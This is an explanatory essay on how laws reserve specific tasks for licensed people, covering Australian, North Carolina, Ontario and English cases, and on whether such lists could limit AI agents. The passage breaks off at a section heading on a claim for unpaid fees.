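# Reserving specific tasks for humans as a limit on AI agents

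## How laws reserve tasks for qualified people

Reserved tasks are acts that the law allows only licensed or authorised people to perform, such as setting a fracture or conducting a lawsuit. Reservation began with a few learned professions, such as medicine and law, and has since spread widely. American states now require licences for more than 800 occupations, including locksmiths and beekeepers in some states, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Staff Guidance on Active Supervision of State Regulatory Boards* (2015).

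Lawmakers and companies have recently begun writing similar lists for AI systems, naming acts that software may not perform, or may perform only after a person agrees. People have little experience yet with how well these lists work, but they have plenty with the rules for professions, which are the source of most of the lists' elements.

### Three ways to write the rule

Suppose someone with a stiff neck goes to a spa, and a worker with no health qualification offers to help. What the worker may do depends on the wording of the law.

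Title protection limits who may use a professional name but not who may do the work. Australia protects titles across its health professions. *What's an offence under the National Law?*, a guide from the national regulator, Ahpra, lists the protected titles, including chiropractor, osteopath and physiotherapist. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly uses one to make people believe they are registered commits an offence. A spa worker who claims no such title may still rub, stretch and advise customers. In psychology, Australia protects only the title, and the Psychology Board of Australia's *Title protection and scope* states that no intervention is reserved for psychologists.

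A legislature can reserve a licensed profession's entire scope of practice, which is the set of acts its members may perform. These scopes tend to be wide. In California, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, only a licensed physician may advertise as someone who "diagnoses, treats, operates for or prescribes for any ailment" or other health condition. A spa worker who put up a sign offering to treat a stiff neck would fall within those words unless another licence or an exception applied. *Changes in Healthcare Professions Scope of Practice*, a guide for American legislators, traces this breadth to physicians, who were the first health workers to win legal protection for their practice and whose work the early laws defined broadly. Later professions had to carve their own work out of medicine's.

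With broad wording, the drafter doesn't have to foresee every harmful act, but it is less clear which acts the law covers. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) includes two relevant conditions for licensing an occupation: its scope should be clearly distinguishable from those of other professions, and its tasks should not be mostly things the public already does. Treating "any ailment" fits poorly with both conditions, since parents routinely do it.

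The remaining option is to reserve a short list of tasks and leave most of the work open. Australia does this in addition to protecting titles. A spa worker there may do almost anything for a stiff neck except manipulate the cervical spine, the sharp thrust commonly called cracking the neck. The Psychology Board counts four areas of practice that the law restricts, each because of an identified risk to public safety, and they include certain dental procedures and prescribing glasses. British Columbia has a similar category for the professions under its governance law. Professional Governance BC's *Regulated and Reserved Practice* (2023) defines a reserved practice as a portion of a profession's wider work that only registrants may perform. Ontario's health law lists 14 controlled acts, and England reserves six kinds of legal activity.

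### The parts of a reservation

The Australian neck rule, section 123 of the *Health Practitioner Regulation National Law (NSW)* on the legal database AustLII, is short enough to examine part by part.

The law defines the reserved task by a physical act. Ahpra describes manipulation of the cervical spine as a fast, short thrust that carries the neck joints past their usual range of movement, which an inspector can see. When Queensland's Health Ombudsman looked into a massage teacher, an investigator recorded 14 of the teacher's YouTube videos. In a case published by Queensland Judgments, the Ombudsman alleged that the videos showed this kind of manipulation. The two sides had to argue about what happened to the necks, whereas under a rule about treating ailments they could have argued at length over what counts as treatment.

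Registered chiropractors, osteopaths, doctors and physiotherapists may perform the act, as may anyone a regulation adds. An exception lets students on approved courses perform it, because otherwise nobody could lawfully learn how.

Delegation means letting someone else perform a task on one's behalf while keeping responsibility for it. Section 123 does not provide for delegation, but the dental rule does. Ahpra explains that a person may carry out a restricted dental act if a dentist or dental prosthetist has ordered it. Delegation often makes a reservation workable, because qualified people are scarce and much of their work is routine. It also lets unqualified people perform the reserved act, so the reservation's effectiveness depends heavily on how closely the qualified person supervises them.

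The last two parts are the penalty and the enforcer. An individual who breaks the neck rule faces a fine of up to A$60,000, up to three years in prison, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to A$120,000. Ahpra, the enforcer, sorts complaints by risk. It closes low- and moderate-risk cases once the person complies and sends serious ones to an inspector. It prosecutes only when a conviction is reasonably likely and prosecution would serve the public interest.

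### Why reserve a task, and who gains

The standard justification for reserving tasks is that customers cannot judge quality and that some errors are grave or irreversible. *Scope of Practice*, an EBSCO reference article, makes the first point by noting that the public may not understand the education, credentials and experience a discipline requires. Neck manipulation illustrates both points. A Queensland case about a practitioner's technique, published by Queensland Judgments, concerned a risk that was rare but potentially very serious. Because the harm is rare, a customer could be satisfied with fifty such treatments and still have learned almost nothing about the danger of the next one.

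The two halves of this argument support different rules. If the only problem were that customers cannot tell a trained practitioner from an untrained one, title protection would mostly solve it, because customers could look for the title. Banning everyone else from the act requires the stronger premise that the harm is bad enough to override the choice of a customer who knows the provider is unqualified and wants the cheaper service anyway. With a short list, the drafter at least has to defend that premise for each act. British Columbia, for example, states a "protective purpose" for each reserved practice, such as public safety or the protection of the environment.

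The standard objection is that incumbents gain from excluding rivals, because those who remain can charge more when there are fewer sellers. The people who know a field well enough to say which of its tasks are dangerous also usually earn their living from it, so legislatures get expert advice on what to reserve from interested parties. A given reservation may still make people safer, and researchers have studied whether restricting the work of nurses, midwives, home repairers and others has done so. But the problem has arisen in practice, as in a dispute over teeth whitening.

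### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

North Carolina's Dental Practice Act reserves several tasks for dentists and the people they supervise. One is removing "stains, accretions or deposits" from human teeth. Around 2003, salons, spas and mall kiosks in the state began to sell teeth whitening, and dentists began to complain to the State Board of Dental Examiners, a state agency with eight members, six of them licensed dentists.

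The fullest account of what followed is a July 2011 decision by D. Michael Chappell, an administrative law judge at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the case. The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners attached the decision to its *Petition for Review* (2012). Dentists commonly charged $400 to $500 for whitening, while the salons and kiosks charged $75 to $150. At least 47 dentists complained about these new competitors, and many mentioned their prices or enclosed their advertisements. Only one of the dentists reported that anybody had been hurt, and only three of the Board's investigations involved a report of injury.

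From 2006 the Board sent at least 47 letters to teeth-whitening businesses and their suppliers, most of which contained the words "You are hereby ordered to CEASE AND DESIST". In November 2007 it wrote to 11 mall owners and managers, calling the whitening kiosks illegal and asking for help. It also had the state's cosmetology board post a warning to salons.

The Board had no authority to give orders to non-dentists. It could ask a state court for an injunction, but in announcing its June 2010 complaint, the FTC emphasized that the Board had sent its own orders instead. The letters looked official, and people obeyed them. Salons stopped offering whitening, and malls refused leases. One manufacturer's retail sales of whitening products in North Carolina had exceeded $1 million a year, and according to Chappell, they fell to zero.

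Chappell ruled against the Board, and in December 2011 the FTC (2011) upheld the decision, concluding that the Board's conduct had raised prices and reduced choice. The final order stopped the Board from issuing commands to non-dentists, but the Board could still investigate them, take them to court and state its opinion that a whitening method might be unlawful.

The Board had argued that it was protecting the public from unsafe whitening. Chappell did not weigh the evidence for this, because under American antitrust law competitors who shut out a rival cannot justify doing so by arguing that the rival's product is dangerous. Chappell also did not decide whether whitening counts as removing stains. The record contains strong evidence of how the Board behaved and what its members stood to gain, but no finding on whether whitening at a kiosk was safe, so someone could accept all of its facts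 and still think whitening should be left to dentists.

By the time the case reached the US Supreme Court, the issue was whether the Board was immune from antitrust law. Courts have exempted some acts of state governments since 1943, and the Board claimed the exemption as a state agency. In February 2015 the Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. Eric Fraser's *Opinion analysis* (2015), written for SCOTUSblog, explains the Court's rule that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises what it does. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to overrule or change them. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought it enough that North Carolina had made the Board a state agency, and pointed out that dentists were regulating themselves before the country had an antitrust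 statute.

The Court did not decide who counts as an "active market participant", how many of them amount to control, or how much supervision is enough. FTC staff tried to fill those gaps with guidance later that year, according to an article in the National Law Review. Some states acted on their own, and the same article describes a health commissioner who gained the power to change or reject a board's decision. The Court also did not hold that non-dentists may whiten teeth. The ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners* reported that state law did not specify whether dentistry includes whitening, and Doyle (2015), in *Supreme Court says 'open wide' to North Carolina teeth-whitening business*, noted that the decision did not by itself strike down the state's restrictions.

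Alabama's dentists already had a way around the ruling. According to the Institute for Justice, a group that campaigns against such laws, in 2008 the state's dental board began ordering non-dentists to stop, and in 2011 the legislature wrote the ban into statute. It is a crime there for a non-dentist even to instruct the public in the use of a bleaching product. Antitrust law generally does not apply to state legislatures, so the Supreme Court's decision makes it harder for incumbents to extend a reservation themselves but does little to stop them from persuading lawmakers to do it.

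### AI agents and the appeal of a list

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little step-by-step direction. For example, an agent can book a holiday flight, whereas a chatbot only writes suggestions for the trip. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent from January 2025, used a web browser by clicking, typing and scrolling.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, borrows an example in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves almost everything open, including which platforms the agent may use, when it must consult the user and whether it can delegate work to other agents. People usually manage human representatives by setting the right incentives, monitoring their work and punishing breaches. Kolt doubts that these methods will work for agents whose decisions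 nobody can interpret or keep up with, given their speed and scale.

A list of reserved tasks looks attractive because it names acts. Whoever applies it only has to recognise an act, such as a payment, a prescription or a court filing, and does not have to measure the agent's intelligence or work out its motives. The list also does not need rewriting each time a more capable model comes out. Some existing reservations may already apply to AI. California's attorney general advised in January 2025 that state law prohibits AI from practising licensed professions such as medicine, according to WSGR Data Advisor. But that prohibition covers a broad scope of practice with unclear limits, and it is far from obvious whether software that suggests stretches for a stiff neck is practising medicine.

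Other parts of a reservation are harder to apply to AI agents. Courts cannot imprison an agent, so the penalty has to fall on a company or a person. Someone also has to notice when an agent performs a reserved task, which is harder at the speed and scale that worry Kolt.

People have also found ways to defeat a reservation while obeying its letter. Nominal sign-off is approval by a qualified person who has not examined the matter enough to form a judgment. Relabelling is offering a reserved service under a name that the rule does not cover, such as "wellness" for therapy. Task splitting is dividing a reserved task into parts, none of which is reserved. Some of North Carolina's teeth-whitening businesses came close to task splitting by supplying the tray, the solution and the light but leaving the customer to put the tray in. In 2008 the Board's lawyer told one would-be kiosk owner that the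 prohibition applied no matter who put the tray in.

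## Ontario's controlled acts in health care

Ontario chose its list of reserved health care tasks more deliberately than North Carolina, where the legislature never made clear whether whitening teeth was dentistry and dentists decided the question themselves. Ontario's list came out of a six-year review. The reviewers wanted to open most health care to competition and reserve only the dangerous parts.

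### From professions to acts

Lemmens and Ghimire (2019) write in *Regulation of Health Professions in Ontario* that physicians in the province had used state regulation to build a monopoly that also controlled the work of other health workers. Official reports in 1970 and 1980 called for reform. In 1982 the health minister announced a review led by a Toronto lawyer, which ran from 1983 to 1989. The review team heard from 39 health occupations and invited each to comment on the others' submissions.

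After two years, the team published nine criteria for deciding which occupations could regulate themselves. The work had to fall within the health ministry's remit and pose a risk of harm to the public. A significant number of practitioners had to be working without effective supervision, and there had to be no other suitable way to regulate them. The occupation needed a distinct body of knowledge, educational requirements for entry, and enough members willing to support a regulator. Its leaders had to have shown they could put the public interest first, and its members had to seem likely to comply.

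The team judged that 24 occupations qualified. It rejected opticians, and it rejected naturopaths partly for lacking a body of knowledge. The 1991 legislation included opticians anyway, and naturopaths were added in 2007. Lemmens and Ghimire suspect that politics may ultimately decide which professions are included.

The review used those nine criteria, only one of which concerns danger, to select professions. It selected acts by their potential for harm. In a note on the 13 "licensed acts" in its 1989 draft law, the review explained that it had deleted an earlier statement of this rationale as unnecessary and possibly confusing. *Regulation of Ontario's Health Profession* (1989), a hostile pamphlet by the Association of Concerned Citizens for Preventive Medicine, quotes the draft at length. The final law gives no reason for any particular act, whereas British Columbia states a protective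 purpose for each of its reserved practices. Anyone who wants to argue that an act no longer belongs on Ontario's list has to guess what danger the drafters had in mind.

The legislature enacted the draft as the Government of Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991*. Nobody may perform a controlled act while providing health care to another person unless the statute for their profession authorises it or an authorised professional has delegated it to them. Each profession still has a scope of practice, but that scope no longer excludes other people. In *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts*, the respiratory therapists' regulator, CRTO, explains that any task that is not a controlled act is in the "public domain", so anyone competent may do it. One of its examples is giving a patient medicine by mouth, whereas giving it by injection is a controlled act.

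### What is on the list

The list now has 14 acts, which fall into rough groups.

| Group | Controlled acts |
|---|---|
| Telling patients what is wrong | Communicating a diagnosis |
| Entering the body | Procedures below the skin or other surfaces; injections and inhaled substances; putting instruments or fingers into body openings |
| Applying force or energy | Setting fractures and dislocations; thrusting the spine past its usual range; applying listed forms of energy, such as electricity for defibrillation |
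| Supplying drugs and devices | Prescribing, dispensing, selling or compounding drugs; prescribing or dispensing glasses and contact lenses; prescribing hearing aids; fitting or dispensing certain dental devices |
| Managing events that can turn dangerous | Managing labour and delivering babies; allergy tests that can provoke a significant reaction |
| Treating serious mental disorders | Psychotherapy, within limits |

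Most of the wording describes something an onlooker could see. Ontario's spinal act, like Australia's neck rule, is defined by "a fast, low amplitude thrust", but it covers the whole spine. Another act is "setting or casting a fracture of a bone".

The diagnosis clause was harder to word. The list reserves communicating "a diagnosis identifying a disease or disorder as the cause of symptoms", and only where the speaker could reasonably foresee that the patient would rely on it. The 1989 draft did not include the reliance condition. Examining someone, taking a history and privately forming a view are outside the controlled act, so an unlicensed person can do most of the work of diagnosis without breaking the rule, provided they don't tell the patient their conclusion.

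*Guidance for Health Professionals*, a law-firm article, explains that because scopes of practice overlap, the law authorises some professions to perform the same controlled act, or parts of it, and gives other professions no controlled acts. Members of six regulators, including those for nurses, occupational therapists and doctors, may perform the psychotherapy act. Sharing acts between professions was the main break with the older system. The legislature can now let a profession do more by adding an act to its statute, without taking any authority away from physicians.

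### The harm clause

A short list of controlled acts will miss some dangerous conduct. For example, an unlicensed healer might persuade a customer with diabetes to stop taking insulin. The customer could die, even though the healer did not inject, prescribe or diagnose anything.

Section 30 of the Act forbids anyone from treating people or advising them about their health where it is reasonably foreseeable that "serious bodily harm may result", including harm from something left undone. Regulated professionals are exempt only while they stay within their own profession's scope, so a dentist who gave reckless advice about cancer drugs could also break this rule. A first offence carries the same penalty as performing a controlled act without authority, which is a fine of up to C$25,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine doubles for later offences.

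The drafters had first tried a much wider clause. The 1989 version, as the Association of Concerned Citizens for Preventive Medicine quotes it, covered advice that "may result in a risk of harm", and it counted any pain as harm. That would have defeated the purpose of the list by reserving almost all health care again. The final clause is narrow enough to leave the public domain mostly open, but it has the vagueness that the list was supposed to avoid. People can check beforehand whether they are about to set a fracture, but they may learn only from a court whether serious harm was foreseeable.

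The two rules can apply together. In *College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario v Ghalamghash*, the doctors' regulator brought an application against someone who was not a member, and the decision cites both the controlled acts and the harm clause.

### How an unauthorised person may lawfully perform an act

Take an injection, and someone with no licence who wants to give one. There are several lawful routes.

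Under the Act's exceptions, a person may give an injection as first aid or temporary help in an emergency, to a member of their own household, or while helping someone with the routine activities of living. Students may give injections under supervision if the act is within the scope of the profession they are training for. The exceptions differ by act, so the household exception allows a parent to inject a child but not to set the child's broken arm.

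Exemptions come from regulations, which a minister can change with cabinet approval and without a new vote in the legislature. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 107/96* (1996), as it stood in 2023, exempted ear and body piercing, electrolysis, cosmetic tattooing and male circumcision as part of a religious tradition. Tattooing puts needles into the skin, so the exemptions evidently reflected custom as well as risk. The same regulation let any person give Covid-19 vaccines for an organisation with a government agreement, provided that a doctor, nurse or pharmacist was on the premises and available to help. An authority that reserves a common task needs a quick way to let others do it when there are too few qualified people.

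The remaining route is delegation, which doctors do by direct order or medical directive. With a direct order, a doctor tells the assistant to give a specific injection to a specific patient at a specific time. A medical directive is an order that doctors write in advance for any patient who meets its conditions. It must describe the procedure in detail, list the clinical conditions and circumstances that must be present and the reasons not to go ahead, identify who may act on it, and be signed by the doctors responsible. The Ontario Medical Association (OMA) says medical directives are the more common method.

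An order doesn't always amount to delegation. Nurses have their own statutory authority to give injections once a doctor or other specified professional orders them, whereas an unlicensed assistant needs delegated authority. *Delegation of Controlled Acts* (2014), from the respiratory therapists' regulator (CRTO), holds that professionals may delegate performing an act but not ordering it. On that view, an assistant may give an injection, but someone qualified must decide that the patient should have it.

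### What the delegating doctor must check

The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which regulates doctors, sets out their rules for delegation in *Delegation of Controlled Acts* (1999), a policy last revised in May 2026. The policy's main principle is that delegation should be "a physician extender, not a physician replacement".

Doctors may delegate only acts they can perform competently themselves, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the delegate has the knowledge, skill and judgment to perform them safely. They must assess each new patient beforehand or, if that is impossible, within two business days of the delegate starting the act. Hospitals, public health programmes and some other settings are exempt from the assessment rule. The patient must know that a delegate will be involved. Doctors must normally be on site unless another suitable doctor is there or the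 risk is low, and they must review the records afterwards. They may not delegate psychotherapy, or delegate any act mainly for money or convenience.

The conduct in a case that the CPSO (2016) decided in July 2016 broke many of these principles. Three years earlier, a physician phoned the regulator anonymously about a walk-in clinic in downtown Toronto. Investigators arrived unannounced and learned from the receptionist that the clinic's family doctor had been away for a month. A physician assistant, whose job is to treat patients under a doctor's supervision, was seeing patients with no doctor on the premises. Some were walk-ins with no established relationship with the absent doctor. When patients needed medication, though never narcotics, the assistant entered it in the electronic record, printed the prescription and used the doctor's stamp.

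The doctor told the regulator he was at home sick when he was abroad, and he gave further wrong accounts of his travels before correcting them. The assistant had some supervision, since he had remote access to most of the records and she could usually reach him about hard cases. But she had started on verbal orders and later drew up the medical directives herself. An expert who reviewed the charts found that only one met the criteria for delegation. The discipline committee suspended the doctor for nine months and barred him from delegating to unregulated health workers. He also repaid C$16,734 that he had billed the province for visits he had not attended.

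The stamp was a nominal sign-off that made every prescription look as though a doctor had considered it. A patient holding a stamped prescription may have had no reason to suspect anything. The charts were poor, with notes that looked copied and pasted, but the expert read them only after another physician's tip had set off the investigation. In a different case, described in *Guidance for Health Professionals*, a doctor left pre-signed prescription pads for foreign-trained graduates who were not registered in Ontario. A patient's complaint started that investigation.

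The regulator has since moved from principles towards fixed rules. According to CPSO Dialogue's *Delegation of Controlled Acts* (2021), its 2021 policy left doctors to weigh the risks of each situation, reasoning that no single approach could suit them all. By September 2025, its complaints committee was having trouble enforcing the policy. CPSO staff (2025) reported that an exception for "the patient's best interest" had let doctors delegate care for people who were not their patients more often than intended. The regulator replaced the exception with a closed list of circumstances. The province's medical association and the physician assistants' association warned that the changes might reduce access to care, and the regulator loosened the rules for remote areas in response.

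Recent complaints suggest why the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (CPSO) wanted firmer rules on delegation. CPSO Dialogue's *Case Scenarios in Delegation* (2025) describes a virtual clinic where a patient talked to someone they took for a doctor, then received a prescription signed by a physician who had never assessed them. In another scenario, an unregistered foreign-trained doctor was essentially running a walk-in clinic alone.

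Firmer rules still allow clinics to split tasks. The two-day assessment applies only when a delegate performs a controlled act, and the CPSO (2026) advises that taking a history or conducting a physical examination does not trigger it. A clinic can therefore have an unlicensed person do nearly the whole consultation and bring in a doctor for the diagnosis and the prescription. This could be a sensible use of a scarce doctor or an empty formality, depending on how carefully the doctor reviews the unlicensed person's notes.

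### The fourteenth act

Psychotherapy was not among the 13 acts in the 1989 draft. The legislature added it in 2007 but did not bring it into force. A regulator for psychotherapists opened in April 2015, but anyone could still provide psychotherapy, according to the law-firm article *The Ontario Government Has Proclaimed the Controlled Act of Psychotherapy*. The act took effect on 30 December 2017, but a regulation exempted everybody from it until the end of 2019, so it restricted nobody for more than twelve years after the legislature passed it.

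Part of the difficulty was the definition. A provider performs the act only if all of the following are true:

- the provider is treating an individual;
- the treatment uses a psychotherapy technique;
- the provider delivers it through a therapeutic relationship;
- the individual has a serious disorder of thought, cognition, mood, emotional regulation, perception or memory;
- the disorder may seriously impair the person's judgement, insight, behaviour, communication or social functioning.

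The section does not define "serious", "psychotherapy technique" or "therapeutic relationship". Lawyers found it hard to tell which therapies qualified, and the minister asked an advisory council to clarify. According to *Further Clarity on the Meaning of the Controlled Act of Psychotherapy from HPRAC*, the council reported in November 2017, but the public did not see the report until March 2018, after the act had come into force.

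An unlicensed coach might hold weekly sessions with each of two clients, helping them question their bleakest thoughts. One client is miserable after a divorce but goes to work and sees friends. The other is so depressed that he has stopped eating and believes his family would be better off without him. The sessions with the first client are probably lawful and those with the second probably are not, even if the coach does exactly the same things in both. An inspector can identify a neck thrust by looking at what the practitioner did, but in this case has to establish how ill the client was.

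The coach has the same problem. To stay within the law, the coach must judge whether a client's disorder is serious, but an unlicensed person who shares that conclusion with the client may be performing another controlled act, communicating a diagnosis.

People can still sell many services under these rules. The psychotherapists' regulator, CRPO, accepts that some psychotherapy tools and techniques are in the public domain and that anyone may provide them. The Act also protects counselling about emotional, social, educational or spiritual matters, as long as it doesn't include communications, such as a diagnosis, that the law authorises professionals to make. Grief counselling, career coaching and help with a difficult marriage can all qualify. Coaches are not allowed to call themselves psychotherapists, but they can find customers without the title. Using a different label is no defence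 for someone who treats a serious disorder, because the definition depends on the treatment and the client, but it does make the case harder to notice and prove.

The two-year exemption gave organisations time to adapt. CMHO's *Adapting to the Regulation of Psychotherapy in Ontario*, a toolkit for children's mental health agencies, included the option of changing services so that staff no longer performed the controlled act. Such a change might send very ill children to qualified therapists, or it might leave the same staff doing much the same work under a milder description. It would be hard for an outsider to tell which had happened by using the definition.

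The harm clause in section 30 doesn't help with talking treatments, because the section excludes counselling about emotional matters. An unlicensed healer whose advice about insulin foreseeably endangers someone breaks the clause, but a counsellor may not break it by giving equally dangerous advice about despair. Nearly all the protection for people receiving talking treatments therefore has to come from the least precise item on the list of controlled acts.

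### Did the list reduce harm?

No known study has measured whether Ontario's list reduced injuries. The law covers the whole province, so researchers can't compare parts of Ontario with and without it. The controlled act of psychotherapy might have offered a clearer test, since its restriction began to apply in practice on 1 January 2020, but within months the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted both people's mental health and how they got treatment.

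The discipline cases show that some doctors delegated badly, but they give no rate of injury and leave out everyone the prohibition deterred. Lemmens and Ghimire find serious weaknesses in Ontario's system, including slow investigations and a reluctance to question professionals in positions of power. They attribute the main problems to professional self-interest and the complexity of the rules. They are criticizing self-regulation as a whole, and their criticism would apply whether the province reserved 14 acts or entire fields of practice. The argument for the list is still mostly its designers' original one, that it leaves more work open to more people and that most of the acts it reserves are plainly dangerous when untrained people perform them.

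### Software and controlled acts

Ontario's regulators have begun to advise on AI, but none appears to have stated whether software can perform a controlled act or receive one by delegation. The doctors' regulator, CPSO, updated its *Advice to the Profession* (2025) on AI in August 2025. *New Advice Document Supports Expanded Use of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), in its magazine CPSO Dialogue, describes guidance on AI scribes, which write up consultations, and on tools for intake, triage and clinical decision support. The dentists' regulator, RCDSO, also addresses the professional who uses the tool, and its *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* says that dentists' responsibility for patients' wellbeing applies when AI supports the care.

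Section 27 of Ontario's law prohibits a "person" from performing a controlled act and lets a professional delegate it to a "person". A medical directive lists conditions and reasons to stop, so it seems like something a program could follow. But the doctor must also be satisfied of the delegate's judgment, and the delegate must introduce themselves accurately to patients. These duties were written with a human assistant in mind. On the ordinary meaning of these words, a doctor could not delegate an injection to a robot or a diagnosis to a chatbot, though the doctor might still use either as a tool when performing the act personally.

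The law is less clear when no professional is involved. If a company's chatbot tells someone that their chest pain is only heartburn, and the person foreseeably relies on it, the company may have communicated a diagnosis, or it may only have supplied a product, in which case no "person" communicated one. If a chatbot offers therapy, it is also unclear whether anyone can have a "therapeutic relationship" with software. *Therapy bots*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, contrasts such products with human therapists, who must qualify and often answer to a regulator, and argues that the chatbots' effects will depend heavily on how, or whether, governments regulate them.

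## England's reserved legal activities and the Mazur case

Parliament reserved six legal activities in the Legal Services Act 2007, all of which custom or earlier statutes had already restricted. It did not choose them by asking which acts were dangerous, the method Ontario's reviewers used for health care. Anyone in England or Wales who carries on a reserved activity without authorisation or an exemption commits a crime. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of the legal professions, sets out the definitions in *Reserved legal activities*.

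| Reserved legal activity | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Exercising a right of audience | Appearing before a court, addressing it and questioning witnesses |
| Conducting litigation | Starting, prosecuting and defending court proceedings, and formal steps connected with them |
| Reserved instrument activities | Preparing documents that transfer or mortgage land, lodging them for registration, and preparing certain other legal documents |
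| Probate activities | Preparing the papers that someone needs to obtain, or oppose, authority over a dead person's estate |
| Notarial activities | Work that notaries customarily did under a statute of 1801 |
| Administering oaths | Exercising the powers of a commissioner for oaths |

### An inherited list

In 2010 Stephen Mayson and Olivia Marley of the Legal Services Institute, part of the College of Law, tried to find out why each activity was reserved. They called the reasoning "obscure", and the New Law Journal reported that they had found evidence that at least some reservations were meant to protect the legal profession. Mayson wrote in 2011 that the history showed no coherent policy.

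Notaries are the exception, because Parliament gave a reason. The preamble to the *Public Notaries Act 1801* states that the law was for "the better prevention of illiterate and inexperienced persons" becoming notaries. According to Legal Futures' *LSB "unwise" to change reserved activities without proper criteria, warns Mayson*, lawyers got their monopoly on conveyancing, the legal work of transferring land, in 1804 to appease them over taxes.

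Violet and McCrone (2023), two of the Board's staff, went through the list again in *Mapping unregulated legal services*, a paper for the Board's March 2023 meeting. They describe the limit on who may address a court as a centuries-old artefact, which people now usually justify as protecting the public from unqualified advocates. They report that the original reason for restricting the conduct of litigation is unknown. Probate used to be more tightly restricted, since a 1974 statute allowed only solicitors, barristers and notaries even to take instructions for it. Statute already caps many of the fees for oaths, so they doubt that consumers would gain much from any change to that restriction.

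A rule with a bad origin can still do some good, so it is better to judge the six reserved activities by whether they match the dangers of legal work now. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), whose market study Violet and McCrone draw on, thought the two court activities did, because advocacy is technically difficult and a badly run case can do severe and possibly irreparable harm. The CMA was much less convinced by the reservations for land and probate. When someone buys a house, the reserved part is preparing the documents. The reservation doesn't cover the larger risks, which are that nobody properly checks whether ownership has passed, or that whoever is holding the buyer's money loses it. Probate has the same gap, because the law reserves the application papers but lets anybody handle the estate's money.

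The exemptions don't closely match the risk of harm either. An unqualified friend may prepare a land transfer or probate papers for free but not for a fee, although mistakes would do just as much harm. The distinction makes more sense as a limit on who may sell the service.

### What anyone may do

Most legal work is outside the list. Anyone may give legal advice, negotiate a dispute or represent someone outside court, and charge for it. *An unfair divide?* (Robins, 2010) reported Mayson's estimate that about 80% of what law firms do is unreserved. Someone with no legal training can lawfully set up as an employment adviser, although pretending to be a barrister is a separate offence.

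Solicitors must follow their regulator's rules even when they do unreserved work, but an unregulated adviser doing the same work has no legal regulator. Mayson called this a "regulatory gap", because clients get the protection of regulation only if they happen to choose a lawyer.

Wills are the best-known example of unreserved legal work. The Act expressly excludes them from the documents it reserves, so anyone may write them for money. Customers can't judge the quality of a will, since mistakes are usually discovered only after the customer has died. Solicitors still write the largest share of wills, but that share fell from 55% in 2023 to 49% in 2025, according to an IRN survey cited by the Law Society, which represents solicitors. Specialist will-writing services had 19%.

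### The test of wills

The Legal Services Board wanted to know whether will-writing should become a seventh reserved activity. With the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the Office of Fair Trading and a consumer panel, it commissioned a study in which ordinary people bought wills they actually needed. The customers also filled in a questionnaire about their families, property and wishes, so that assessors could compare what each person wanted with what the will would do (IFF Research, *Understanding the consumer experience of will-writing services*).

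A solicitor and a specialist will-writer assessed every will. If they disagreed about whether it passed, three more assessors looked at it and the majority decided. A will failed if it was legally invalid or if its quality was poor or very poor.

| Who wrote the will | Wills assessed | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solicitors | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Specialist will-writers | 24 | 5 | 21% |
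| Customers, using a paper pack or online service | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| Banks and affiliate groups such as trade unions | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All | 101 | 26 | 26% |

Most of the failures were for poor quality, and only eight of the 101 wills were invalid. One will would have left all the shares in a company to a 13-year-old. In another case, the customer had two incompatible wishes, that a current partner could stay in the home for up to two years and that the home would pass outright to an ex-wife.

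Solicitors, who have years of training and are regulated, did no better than will-writers, who are not required to be trained or regulated. But the samples, 41 wills in one group and 24 in the other, are too small to show that the two groups are equally good. The true failure rates could differ by 15 percentage points or more in either direction. The customers also chose their own providers, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The Law Society objected that the Board was giving the results too much weight, according to Legal Futures' *LSB "putting too much weight" on solicitors' poor score in will-writing*. The Society still supported reserving will-writing.

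Will-writers and solicitors differed more clearly in how they sold. IFF Research also surveyed 500 people who had recently bought a will. Among those who had bought extra services, such as storage, 36% of will-writers' customers felt pressured to buy them, compared with 17% of solicitors' customers. In the same survey, 79% of customers rated the quality of their will at least eight out of ten. If their wills were similar in quality to those the assessors reviewed, many of these satisfied customers had bad wills.

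### The government's refusal

On 13 February 2013, the Legal Services Board recommended adding will-writing to the list of reserved activities, the first addition it had asked for. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, refused, and the Board responded on 14 May in *LSB Reacts To The Governments Decision On Will Writing* (2013).

*Regulatory scope* (Handford, 2013), a paper for the Board, records that the Lord Chancellor accepted that will-writing customers were being harmed and that reservation could help. He refused because he did not think the Board had shown that reservation was the best solution, and he wanted more effort put into alternatives first: voluntary codes, better guidance for lawyers, consumer education and existing consumer law.

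Handford answered that the Board had already considered all of them. The chairman of one trade body estimated that only 20% of the unregulated sector belonged to it and so followed its code, and any firm facing discipline could resign and carry on trading. Educating customers is hard because people rarely buy wills and most believe every provider is regulated. Consumer law depends on somebody complaining, but a will's defects often surface after the customer has died.

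Handford also claimed that the evidence for reserving will-writing was stronger than the evidence for reserving any of the existing six activities. This seems right, given how little evidence Mayson and Marley could find for those six. The proposed reservation had to meet a standard that had not been applied to the existing ones.

It is less clear that the evidence supported excluding anyone from will-writing. The Board did not propose limiting the work to solicitors, which would not improve it if wills written by solicitors fail about as often as those written by others. It wanted will-writers to be able to qualify under proportionate rules, and it wanted the solicitors' regulator to supervise wills specifically, because it had found poor wills among solicitors too. The reservation would mainly have been a way to attach rules to the work, whoever did it.

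### A claim for unpaid fees

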